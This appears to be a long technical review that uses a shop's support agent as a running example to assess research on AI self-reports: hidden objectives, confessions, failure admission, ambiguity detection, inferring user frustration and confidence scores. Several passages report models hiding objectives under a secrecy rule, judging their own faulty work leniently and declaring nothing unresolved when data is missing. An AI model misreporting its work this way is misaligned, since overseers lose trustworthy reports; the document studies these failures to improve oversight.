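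The result should also be read cautiously because the hidden objectives were in the system prompt, so the model could report them by reading its context, without privileged access to an internal state. The model also followed system instructions that conflicted with the user's less often, 61% of the time instead of 72%. The secrecy rule was a system instruction, so some of the new openness may come from this drop in obedience. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids such side effects by training honest reporting into a small set of extra weights, which the software switches off while the main model works.

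### Candour without a reward for it

Most developers can't train the model they use, but they can add a field for unresolved problems to a form it fills in. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested such a field with gpt-5.6-sol. The model read 100 logs in which an agent had sent a query and never received the result. It then answered a question that depended on the missing result and filled in a record with a section for anything unresolved.

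In 70 or 71 of the 100 records, depending on the run, the model said that nothing remained open. It mentioned the missing result in 29 or 30, compared with 5 or 6 when the record had no section for open items. The longer version also had other fields and more detailed descriptions, so the section may not explain the whole difference. In matching logs where the result had arrived, the model never falsely reported missing data with either version.

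In the second run, the record mentioned the gap only when the written answer did too. Both mentioned it 30 times, and both left it out 70 times. Rocchia suggests several possible reasons, including that the model copied the answer it had just written.

Yet when Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs in a preliminary check. Rocchia reports this check only for logs with a missing result, so the model might also answer yes when nothing is missing. Still, it could apparently detect a missing result when asked about one specifically. The shop should ask "did any tool call end without a result?" rather than "is anything unresolved?", or have software check the calls instead.

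The model had not produced the logs, so the test did not measure leniency towards its own work. It does show that a model can make an empty declaration even without that bias.

Training that doesn't reward honest reporting can also change it by accident. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to report its failures, but this training rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, the model solved 34% to 49% of the problems and reported 26% to 90% of its failures.

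Even rounding differences could change the outcome of training. When Feng and colleagues kept the seed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. A penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour on failed problems made admissions more consistent but lowered the small model's success rate.

These models are far smaller than the ones most developers would use. A test with a 32-billion-parameter model also found large variation in reporting, though its problem-solving varied more too. A developer could therefore switch to a new model version that matches the old one's benchmark scores but is much less likely to report its failures.

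### Do confessions escape the leniency?

OpenAI asks the model for a confession after its own answer, which is where Khullar and colleagues found leniency. Wu noticed this overlap and asked whether models judge their own actions more leniently than other models' actions in this format. After seeing the comparison between pairs of models, Wu concluded, with some surprise, that they do.

The two results are compatible, because one compares asking in the original conversation with asking a fresh copy, and the other measures how often the model reports its violations in the original conversation. Suppose 100 answers break an instruction, and an untrained model reports 80 of the violations in the original conversation while a fresh copy finds 90. If training raises the 80 to 88, it has helped, but the fresh copy would still find more.

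OpenAI's finding that most misses came from confusion doesn't rule out leniency either, because a lenient model may judge its own faulty work to be correct. Someone reading its confession would then see an honest mistake.

The questions also differ in form: Khullar and colleagues asked for an overall rating, whereas a confession goes through the instructions one by one and gives reasons. The confession format might reduce leniency even in a model not trained for honest reports, but neither group tested its effect separately.

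Asking the question in the original conversation may also have an advantage. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can use the activations from when it wrote the answer, which might contain information that the transcript lacks. They leave for future work the question of whether models confess more accurately about their own transcripts than about another model's.

The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who asked the fine-tuned model about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. The fine-tuned model was slightly worse at detecting hidden objectives in these transcripts than in its own, and considerably worse at giving their details. It still did far better than the original model, so much of the benefit of fine-tuning carried over to transcripts it had not produced. The experiment didn't measure leniency, because the questions still came at the end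 of the original conversation.

A direct test would start with a model's own answers and an independent record of which instructions they broke. Researchers would ask the model for a confession, before and after training, in both the original conversation and a fresh one, and count missed violations and false admissions. If the trained model did equally well in both conversations and the untrained one did not, training would have removed the leniency. If the untrained model also showed no gap, the lack of leniency would be due to the detailed questions.

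Without that result, the shop's safer choice is to put the transcript and tool results into a user message in a new conversation and ask about each instruction separately. The shop should test this on its agent's recent tickets, including some that failed, and compare the answers with those from the original conversation. A good report on the lamp order would say that it is still a draft and that nothing in the conversation shows which office the customer meant.

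## Judging whether a request is ambiguous or incomplete

A request is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings that lead to different actions. "Send a replacement to my office" is ambiguous when the customer's account lists two offices. A request is underspecified if its meaning is clear but a fact the agent needs is missing. The same request would be underspecified if the account listed only one office, but the courier required a phone number for business deliveries and the shop didn't have one.

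Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, explain why underspecification is harder to notice than ambiguity. An ambiguous request contains its competing readings in its wording, but the wording of an underspecified request doesn't show which fact is missing, because users rarely know what the model lacks. The model can silently assume a value, and the mistake may only show in the final result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, someone who goes to the same office every day may not think to say which one it is.

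### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how models judge a question with how they respond to it. They took 1,000 general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators had marked which questions have several readings. "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on which film the user means. In one setting, the model was given a definition of ambiguity and had to say whether the question was ambiguous, explain its judgement and list the possible readings. In the other, the model only had to answer the question, and a separate model checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question.

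| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

GPT-4.1 recognised three-quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only two of the 575. These models are old, and an instruction to answer may have discouraged them from asking. A wrong guess at a trivia question also does little harm.

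The false alarms suggest that "knowing" in the title overstates the models' ability. GPT-4.1 also labelled half of the clear questions ambiguous. Averaged over both kinds of question, no model's accuracy exceeded about 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Adding detail didn't help much. GPT-4.1 still called 52% of the questions ambiguous in the dataset's rewrites, which spell out one reading of each ambiguous question. If 10 of every 100 requests to the shop were ambiguous, a model with these error rates would flag about 54 requests, of which only 8 would need a clarifying question.

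Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made GPT-4o less likely to call questions ambiguous, whether or not they were. Its false alarm rate fell from 61.9% to 35.8%, but the share of ambiguous questions it recognised also fell, from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question can be answered. Tool results might affect the shop's model in the same way.

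Even a correct label doesn't determine what the model does next. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on problems with no valid answer, such as cot(−540°). One pattern in the activations distinguished these problems from solvable ones before the model began to reply, but the models often answered anyway. That pattern was almost unrelated to the one that produces refusals of harmful requests. Strengthening or weakening the first pattern changed how often the models acknowledged that a problem had no valid answer. This is only an analogy for ambiguous requests, but it shows how a model can detect a flaw in a prompt without acting on it.

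The shop's software therefore has to act on the label. The shop currently requests the form after each turn, when the agent has already created the replacement. The software should instead request `request_ambiguous` before the agent can call the ordering tool, and block the call while the value is true.

### Telling the model to ask

Newer models also tend to guess rather than ask. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous general-knowledge questions, database requests and chart requests. A simulated user revealed a preference only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. Without any instruction about ambiguity, the models handled 19% to 38% of requests without making a wrong assumption or asking a repeated or irrelevant question. Nearly all the faults were wrong assumptions.

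On the general-knowledge questions, telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation but raised repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83. The share of clean conversations fell from 32% to 25%, though on chart requests it rose from 20% to 30%. A longer set of rules, which the researchers refined using 600 conversations from the same datasets, did best on all three kinds of request, with 32% to 45% of conversations clean. Every request in the test was ambiguous, so the results don't show how often these instructions would make a model ask about a clear request.

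### Noticing a gap and naming it

Huang and colleagues tested whether models can tell what information is missing from a problem. They built problems that needed a known number of additional facts to solve, including logic problems that ask whether a statement is true. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had to say how many facts were missing, from 0 to 4, or choose "not sure".

The models called only 0.6% of the problems complete. Every problem lacked something, so a model that always reported a gap would have done better, and the experiment doesn't show how often the models would call a complete problem incomplete. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time on average, and guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

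Naming the missing facts was harder still. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. The models solved the problems once they had the missing facts, so weak reasoning doesn't explain the failures. Current models did so well on simpler school mathematics problems with facts removed that the researchers had to build a harder version.

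The researchers also let the models request facts one at a time and examined the reasoning before the first request. Models were more likely to end up with enough information when this reasoning focused on the relevant missing facts. A general remark that more information was needed had almost no relationship with success. This is a good reason to ask a model to name the missing facts instead of asking for a yes or no.

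In real requests, nobody tells the model to look for missing information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied this with deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first examined how three researchers reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. The original wording most often lacked precise technical terms, preferences about the answer, or limits such as a time or place. The team then removed such details from questions in three existing test sets and used a model to sort the agents' responses into three groups. The model's sorting agreed closely with people's on a sample of 192 responses (κ = 0.92).

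| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

The ranges cover the three test sets with all removable details taken out. When only the limits on time, place or population were missing, GPT-5.4 responded with a clarifying question in less than 2% of cases.

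The reports' scores for meeting the original need fell by 26% to 65%, but the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the question still seems complete, but DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood, and its score halved.

In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no recognition of a gap, perhaps because the agents noticed mainly the larger gaps. Leaving a gap unmentioned isn't always a mistake. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, the answer still got full marks. To score an ambiguity label fairly, researchers need to know which gaps affect the answer.

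### Establishing which gaps matter

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, determine this by experiment. They take office, software and tool-use tasks on which agents do reasonably well, and a model identifies details in the instructions and removes one or two. For example, it might remove the colour from "change the header cells to sky blue". Agents then attempt the altered task several times, and the benchmark's own checks record the final state of each run.

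| Class | What happens in the runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None succeeds |
| Divergent | Some succeed, but the runs end in different states |
| Benign | All reach the same successful state |

They discard a variant if the deletion creates a new task. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a valid request for all users. The final collection has 285 variants.

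Annotators, by contrast, judge the wording, and can misjudge it. AmbigQA labels "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" as ambiguous because the user might mean the first woman to do so. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, rejected this label when they corrected part of the dataset, because "first" has only one answer. They also found questions whose listed readings were incomplete. Some of the errors Su and Cardie counted may therefore be errors in the labels.

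The class that repeated runs assign to a gap can depend on which agent does the task. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the software repairs classed as outcome-critical, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. A gap may also be classed as benign because the agent fills it with a conventional guess, which would be wrong for a user who wanted something else.

The result also depends on what the checks cover. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four agent programs on 48 tasks, making the goal, context or constraints vague or absent. Unclear constraints lowered task completion by only 2 percentage points, but lowered compliance with the original rules by 73 points. For instance, an agent might complete its task by reading a file that the full instructions prohibited. A check of only the finished work would class the unclear constraint as benign.

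In the same experiment, leaving information out lowered success more than making it vague, for all three kinds of information. Pu and colleagues found the reverse with Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks. The model succeeded on 30% of variants with a detail deleted, but on only 19% of those with the detail replaced by a vague phrase. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads the model to guess confidently, whereas a deletion can leave a noticeable gap. Missing information is hard to notice mainly when the remaining text still reads smoothly.

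Pu and colleagues also gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 used it in 81% to 97% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0% to 50%, so language models don't always ask as rarely as they did on the trivia questions. On outcome-critical tool-use tasks, asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%.

The agents also asked questions when they didn't need to. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs with an outcome-critical gap and 58% of runs with a benign one. Developers can change how often an agent asks. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked a third fewer questions, but the improvement from asking fell from 23 to 17 percentage points.

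### Does ambiguity depend on the model?

Tang and colleagues argue that ambiguity isn't only a property of the request. Take the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both films faces a choice, but a model that knows only one has a single answer to give. They call the full set of correct answers W and define the model's own set as:

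M = {answers in W that the model can produce}

The question is ambiguous in the world if W has at least two members, and ambiguous for the model if M does. Their method, CircleClar, estimates M without asking the model whether the question is ambiguous:

1. The model lists all plausible answers, six times.
2. For each answer, it writes a clarified question to which that would be the only answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?"
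3. It answers each clarified question ten times.
4. The software keeps an answer if it is the most common reply and appears in at least 60% of the ten.

The model should ask for clarification if two or more answers remain, answer if one remains, and abstain if none do. Decisions based on this count were generally more accurate than those the model made when asked directly which of the three to do, even when the prompt explained the rule.

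CircleClar's advantage over asking the model to list the answers once was smaller for stronger models. On 100 ambiguous questions with corrected labels, CircleClar's estimated answer sets had an average F1 of 0.74 with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 0.59 for the single list. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. CircleClar takes 28 calls for a question with two candidate answers, while the single list takes one.

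The researchers also tested 100 questions with only one correct answer. The estimated set of answers was exactly right for 80% of them with GPT-5.4-mini and 84% with GPT-5.5, so the method added an incorrect extra answer in at most 20% and 16% of cases, respectively.

Sampling can make a clear request look ambiguous, because answers also vary when the model doesn't know the right one. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that models that looked at their own sampled answers before deciding what to do sometimes made up an ambiguity to explain differences caused by hallucination. CircleClar's fourth step removes many hallucinated answers, but not those the model repeats consistently. Dutta and colleagues tested a simpler sampling method with GPT-5.4 that asked a question only when eight sampled interpretations differed enough. It hardly changed the share of clean conversations.

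The model-dependent definition has a more basic problem for the shop. If the agent has looked up only one of the customer's two offices, the request is unambiguous for the model, and by Tang and colleagues' rule it should go ahead, even though the lamp could go to the wrong building. Their estimate covers only the options the model can offer the user, so the shop's software should put both addresses into the context before the model judges the request.

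### One request, three fields

Suppose that the lamp request has both problems, with two offices on the account and no phone number for the courier. The shop could use any of these three fields:

```json
{
  "request_ambiguous": true,
  "missing_facts": ["phone number for the courier"],
  "rival_readings": [
    "Deliver to the Mill Street office",
    "Deliver to the Harbour Road office"
  ]
}
```

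None of these studies compared the three directly, so the case for each rests on indirect evidence.

The yes/no field is the easiest to score but the least useful to act on, because the software can then send only a generic question such as "Can you provide more details?" *ClarEval* (2026) lists such questions among the main failures of coding agents that have noticed a problem. The correct answer also depends on how "ambiguous" is defined. If it means having several readings and only the phone number is missing, `false` is correct even though the delivery can't go ahead.

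Software can use a list of missing facts to ask clarifying questions, though some entries may be irrelevant. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty and Clarification Requests* (2026), only 42% of Qwen-72B's clarifying questions were relevant to the task. GPT-5-mini was better at choosing when to ask. When it had to answer the items it had asked about, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 91% overall.

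An empty list is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because models often underestimated how much information Huang and colleagues' puzzles lacked. The shop should request the list again after each customer reply. It doesn't need a model to notice a missing phone number, because the courier's requirements are known and software can check for blank fields.

Rival readings are the easiest to verify. The software can check each one against the account and drop any that names an office not listed there, which removes one kind of false alarm. It can also work out the order each reading would produce and skip the question if the orders are identical, much as Pu and colleagues disregard differences that don't affect the outcome. The schema should accept a single reading so that the model doesn't have to invent a second.

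For this request, the shop needs the model to give the possible readings and its own software to check for a phone number. The two readings produce orders with different addresses, so the software asks the customer to choose an office and give a phone number, and holds the order until it has both.

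## Judging the user's state

The shop could ask how a customer feels, just as it can ask which office they mean, but it usually has the model infer the feeling and record it in `user_state`. Developers use similar fields for engagement, intention, expertise and distress. The evidence that could serve as ground truth for these fields has weaknesses.

| State | Possible ground truth | Why it may mislead |
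|---|---|---|
| Frustration | The user's own rating | A polite or hurried user may not admit to it |
| Engagement | Whether the user keeps writing | The user may keep writing because nothing has worked |
| Intention | What the user does next | The user may have changed their mind |
| Expertise | A short test of knowledge | The test may not cover the problem at hand |
| Distress | A questionnaire or a clinician's assessment | It usually comes later, when the feeling may have passed |

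An annotator's label, the user's own rating and the user's later behaviour can also conflict. An annotator might read "ok thanks" as satisfied, while the customer gives the service two stars out of five and orders from the shop again a month later. All three could be accurate, because they measure what the text shows, what the customer felt and what the customer did. The shop has to decide what the field is for before it can say whether a label is right. If the goal is to keep customers, the repeat order matters more than the annotator's opinion.

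Saito and colleagues tested models for detecting dissatisfaction in text chat against users' own reports. Random guessing scored 17.8%, and the best models scored up to 15 percentage points higher. At a typical cut-off, most of these models' flags are still wrong. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one may help, and methods that look for unusual changes appeared particularly effective. A curt "ok" is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction when the customer's earlier messages were long and friendly.

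### Which readings repeat

Krzemińska and colleagues at the telecom company Orange (May 2026) tested whether a model gives the same reading of a user across repeated runs. They divided 15 Polish call-centre calls, 52 minutes in total, into 552 segments. They gave the recording and an accurate transcript to three models that accept audio: GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model processed each segment four times at a temperature of 0.3, with caching off, and returned up to 213 metrics, from word counts to frustration and personality scores.

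The researchers measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC) and called a value of 0.9 or more excellent. The table shows how many metrics reached that level and the average single-run ICC for some classes of metric.

| | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent with one run | 88 | 46 | 126 |
| Excellent when averaging four runs | 159 | 98 | 156 |
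| Affect (emotion) | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Engagement | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Intention | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Efficiency of the conversation | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Personalisation | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Of 213 metrics, 31 met the study's criteria, meaning they were excellent in all three models with a single run. Averaging four runs raised the number to 89.

The average reliability for affect is low, but it varied widely between questions in the class. Ratings of how positive or negative the speaker was had a single-run ICC of 0.88 on Gemini 2.0, 0.91 on Gemini 2.5 and 0.93 on GPT-4o. The class also includes acoustic measurements such as variation in pitch, which had an ICC of 0.04 on Gemini 2.5. Ordinary audio software can calculate pitch, so there is little reason to ask a language model for it.

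The models were also very unstable in reporting how far the speaker's mood had shifted since the previous turn, with ICCs of 0.05, −0.03 and 0.25. A value around zero means that scores for different segments differ no more than chance variation between runs would produce. This is partly because a difference between two scores contains the noise of both, while the real change from one turn to the next is often small. Yet a support system would need to watch for such shifts. The ICCs were higher for whether the consultant needed to respond to the shift, at 0.44, 0.50 and 0.53.

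### What a high ICC can hide

Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ICC of 1.00 for the customer's frustration, compared with 0.55 for Gemini 2.0 and 0.66 for GPT-4o. Its scores were therefore more consistent across runs, but not necessarily more accurate. A model that gave 541 segments a zero and the other 11 the same high score on every run would also have an ICC of 1.00, whether or not the customers in those 11 segments were frustrated.

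Krzemińska and colleagues tried to exclude metrics for which one answer made up at least 99% of the results, but some of these metrics seem to have remained. Gemini 2.0 has an ICC of 0.667 on three yes/no questions: whether a reply contains a contradiction, whether it contains a factual error, and whether it is too long. The formula gives exactly 0.667 if a model answers yes for one segment in three of the four runs and no in every other case. Each of these figures may therefore depend on a single segment.

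Default values can inflate the ICC too. The models had to estimate the customer's personality, and the instructions told them to enter −1 whenever the consultant was speaking. Suppose half the segments are the consultant's, and the customers' scores vary at random around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance between segments is 0.64, almost all of it from the gap between −1 and 0.6, and the average noise variance is 0.005:

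ICC = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.005) = 0.99

The model in this example cannot tell one customer from another, so an ICC calculated from the customers' turns alone would be zero. In the study, the ICC for the agreeableness score was 0.99 or higher on two of the three models. Some of that may come from consistent judgements of customers, but the ICC can't separate this from consistency about who is speaking. A developer who repeats this kind of test should leave out the default values and check how often each answer occurs.

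The study did not test whether any reading was true. Krzemińska and colleagues argue that people are not a stable reference for such judgements, and treat repeatability as a minimum requirement. This is sensible for a live system, since a score that changes on a rerun can't reflect the customer's state.

### Stable readings that differ between models

The researchers also compared the models' values for the 31 metrics that were excellent in every model. They called agreement on a numerical metric near-ideal if two models differed on average by no more than 5% of its observed range, and used Cohen's kappa for yes/no metrics. Only nine of the 31 reached near-ideal agreement for all three pairs of models. Five were in the lowest category for every pair, so each model repeated its own answer but disagreed with the other two.

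Averaging runs did not solve this. Only 19 of the 89 metrics that were excellent after averaging had near-ideal agreement for all pairs. If a shop changes models, its customers' average mood score could jump immediately, even if the shop had confirmed that both models were stable.

A newer version of a model can also lose some of its predecessor's strengths. The ICC for ratings of how well the consultant's personal touches worked fell from 0.96 on Gemini 2.0 to 0.56 on Gemini 2.5, although the newer model was more repeatable overall. All three models are now old, and the sample was only 15 calls in one language, so the individual values matter less than the differences between kinds of question.

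### Frustration in one-word answers

Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, compared models with people, using calls in which an automated voice agent checks on eye patients after treatment. The agent works from a transcript, so the researchers tested how much it loses by not hearing the patient's voice.

Three annotators labelled patients' turns from six calls, and the researchers selected 75 frustrated and 75 calm turns. Pairs of annotators agreed well (κ = 0.67 to 0.78). Five models then judged each turn in isolation, from either the audio or the transcript. In one version, the researchers instructed the models to attend to tone and pacing in the audio, or to the words in the transcript. In the other, they used the same general prompt for both inputs.

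| Model | Audio, told to listen to delivery | Transcript, told to judge the words | Audio, general prompt | Transcript, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.0% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 52.7% | 65.3% | 56.7% | 68.7% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 52.7% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

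The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of frustrated and calm turns that a model labelled correctly. Guessing gives 50%, and a simple classifier that used only the number of words reached 58.0%. Audio improved the scores of the two Gemini 2.5 models by 3 to 5 points when the prompt told them to listen, but there were so few turns that this gain could be chance. Audio gave no gain with the general prompt.

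Overall accuracy hides poor performance on short turns. About 59% of patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in a standard collection of acted emotional speech. Adding 24 calls, labelled by one annotator, brought the number of frustrated one-word turns to 39. From the transcript, every model caught only three or four of them. When told to listen, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 from the audio, but it also wrongly flagged 77 of the 278 calm one-word turns. It caught four with the general prompt, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash caught four even when told to listen.

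The annotators had an advantage because they could listen to the surrounding turns, but context helped the models only a little. On the original six calls, models working from the transcript caught two of the 21 one-word turns without the agent's previous question, and between three and five with it.

The balanced sample also makes detection look easier than it is in practice. In the 24 added calls, which kept their natural mix, 11.5% of turns were frustrated. Suppose a model correctly labels 70% of frustrated turns and 70% of calm ones. In 1,000 turns, it would flag about 80 of the 115 frustrated ones and about 265 of the 885 calm ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

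A "calm" label is not very informative either. In the same 24 calls, both Gemini 2.5 models labelled 491 turns calm on every run from the transcript, but 8.6% of these were frustrated, only a little below the 11.5% rate across all turns. With audio and the instruction to listen, they labelled 288 turns calm, and 5.2% of these were frustrated.

Michael and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't rule out a problem in a short turn from the transcript alone. The result may not apply exactly to the shop's "ok thanks", which was typed, but that message gives the model just as few words to judge from. `user_state` needs an `unclear` option for such messages, or the software will record users as satisfied when there is too little evidence to tell.

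### A frustrated voice with neutral words

Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, varied voice and wording independently. They generated four spoken versions of each of 353 tasks, such as science and mathematics questions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. Eight models answered the questions and, separately, labelled the speaker's tone.

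When the words were neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated-voice clips as frustrated. The frustration was mild, but people could hear a difference. In short excerpts, human listeners labelled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated, and were right 65.3% of the time overall. Seven of the eight models recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so those seven could detect some emotion from tone.

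The title's claim that models "hear" the frustration comes from the two open models, whose activations the researchers could examine. A simple classifier reading the audio-processing layers identified the frustrated voice in a pair of clips 67% of the time in one model and 69% in the other, where guessing gives 50%. When the classifier read the point where the model produces its answer, accuracy fell to 61% in the first model and to about chance (54%) in the second. Information can therefore be present inside a model without reaching the label, as in some of the introspection experiments.

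By contrast, the models labelled 40% to 75% of clips with frustrated wording as frustrated, even though the prompt told them to ignore the words. Their accuracy on the questions hardly changed, which Luo and colleagues count as real robustness because the models had detected the frustration. Unchanged answers to a frustrated voice can't count as robustness in the same way, because the models showed no sign of detecting the frustration.

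Telling the models to judge tone did not solve the problem here, although it had helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on the patient calls. The two experiments used different speech, and Luo and colleagues used synthetic voices. But Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested in both, and each time it missed most of the frustration that only the voice conveyed. A developer should test the exact model and prompt on recordings of real users before relying on audio.

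### Dialect changes stability and scores

Models may also make more errors about some users than others. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, including politeness, aggression and intelligence. Each pair expressed the same intent in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Standard American English (SAE). The models rated every tweet five times on a scale from 1 to 5.

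All three models repeated their scores less often for AAVE than for SAE. Depending on the trait, DeepSeek-V3's consistency was 0.53 to 0.71 for SAE and 0.37 to 0.56 for AAVE. For intelligence, it fell from 0.71 with SAE to 0.56 with AAVE. LLaMA-3.1-8B was much less consistent with both dialects, and its consistency for determination fell from 0.21 to 0.05. If a live system relies on a single score, chance will affect the result more for people who write in AAVE.

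More runs would reduce this difference but not the gap in the scores. Even when the researchers took the majority score of the five runs, the models rated AAVE tweets as less articulate and ruder. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the two versions side by side, the AAVE tweets averaged 2.64 for rudeness and 1.83 for articulation, compared with 2.06 and 3.31 for the SAE tweets. The gaps were generally smaller when the models saw one tweet at a time, which is closer to how a support form works. Telling LLaMA to ignore dialect in its ratings helped with some traits but was unreliable.

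The models are old, and they rated traits of tweets rather than the state of a user. Crowd workers also wrote the SAE versions by translating real AAVE tweets, so some of the gap may come from tidier writing rather than dialect. Still, a frustration label depends on many of the same cues as a rudeness score. A shop could have fluent speakers write the same complaints in both dialects and compare how often the model flags each version. If most of the shop's customers write in SAE, an overall accuracy figure would not show a difference between the dialects.

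### Steering one reply or describing many

Krzemińska and colleagues distinguish between using a score to adapt a conversation as it happens and using it to study conversations afterwards. A live system acts on one label for one person. If that label is wrong, the agent may apologise to a contented customer or carry on cheerfully with one who is about to leave, and a correct label for the next customer doesn't make up for the mistake.

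Averages of these judgements over many conversations can tolerate random errors, and they include people who never give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) used sentiment in programmers' messages to study satisfaction with a chat assistant. Over nine weeks, 372 users took about 36,000 turns. The method could score any message that followed a reply, while thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were far sparser. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model scored satisfaction from 1 to 5, and researchers reviewed the scores by hand, looking for signs such as thanks and complaints. This review checks whether readers agree with the model, but not whether the users were satisfied.

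Averaging leaves systematic errors in place. If p is the true share of frustrated customers, r the share of them that the model catches, and s the share of other customers it correctly clears, the share it reports is:

reported share = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

Suppose r is 0.6 and s is 0.9. If 10% of customers are frustrated, the model reports 15%. If the true share doubles to 20%, the model reports 20%, so the shop sees a rise of only a third. When r and s are known, it can recover the true share:

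p = (reported share + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

With a reported share of 15%, this gives 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. The shop could estimate r and s by asking a random sample of customers how they felt, although those who reply may differ from those who don't.

The correction fails if the error rates change between the groups that the shop compares. In the 24 added patient calls, the true share of frustrated turns differed by 21 points between short and long turns, but the share that four of the five models reported from the transcript differed by 26 to 40 points. If customers on phones write shorter messages than customers on computers, they could look calmer in the shop's statistics when they are not. A difference in error rates between dialects would have the same effect, and a new model version could shift the whole series.

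The shop can therefore use `user_state` to track broad trends, as long as it keeps the model fixed and checks the error rates for each group. During a live conversation, it can act on more direct evidence by passing customers to a person when they ask for one or when the same problem comes up a third time. If a customer writes "ok thanks", it can ask whether the problem is solved.

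## Confidence scores and the decision to act on a label

The shop's software passes a conversation to a person when `confidence` is below 0.7. The rule helps only if `confidence` tends to be lower on forms that contain a mistake. If the model gives nearly every form 0.9, the software will rarely pass a conversation to a person, however many forms are wrong.

### From token probabilities to stated numbers

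Early work relied on token probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models answer a question and then judge whether the answer was true or false. The probability of the token "True" distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better when the model first saw several other answers it had generated. The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. On unfamiliar kinds of task, these predictions still helped identify the questions a model could answer, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

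In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had chat models write a probability as text. On a set of science questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.219 when the researchers estimated its probabilities from repeated answers, 0.201 when it stated a confidence, and 0.056 when it listed four possible answers with a probability for each. But the stated probabilities were hardly better for deciding which answers to trust. On a measure of how accurate the answers are when only the most confident are kept, the three methods scored 0.820, 0.843 and 0.815 respectively.

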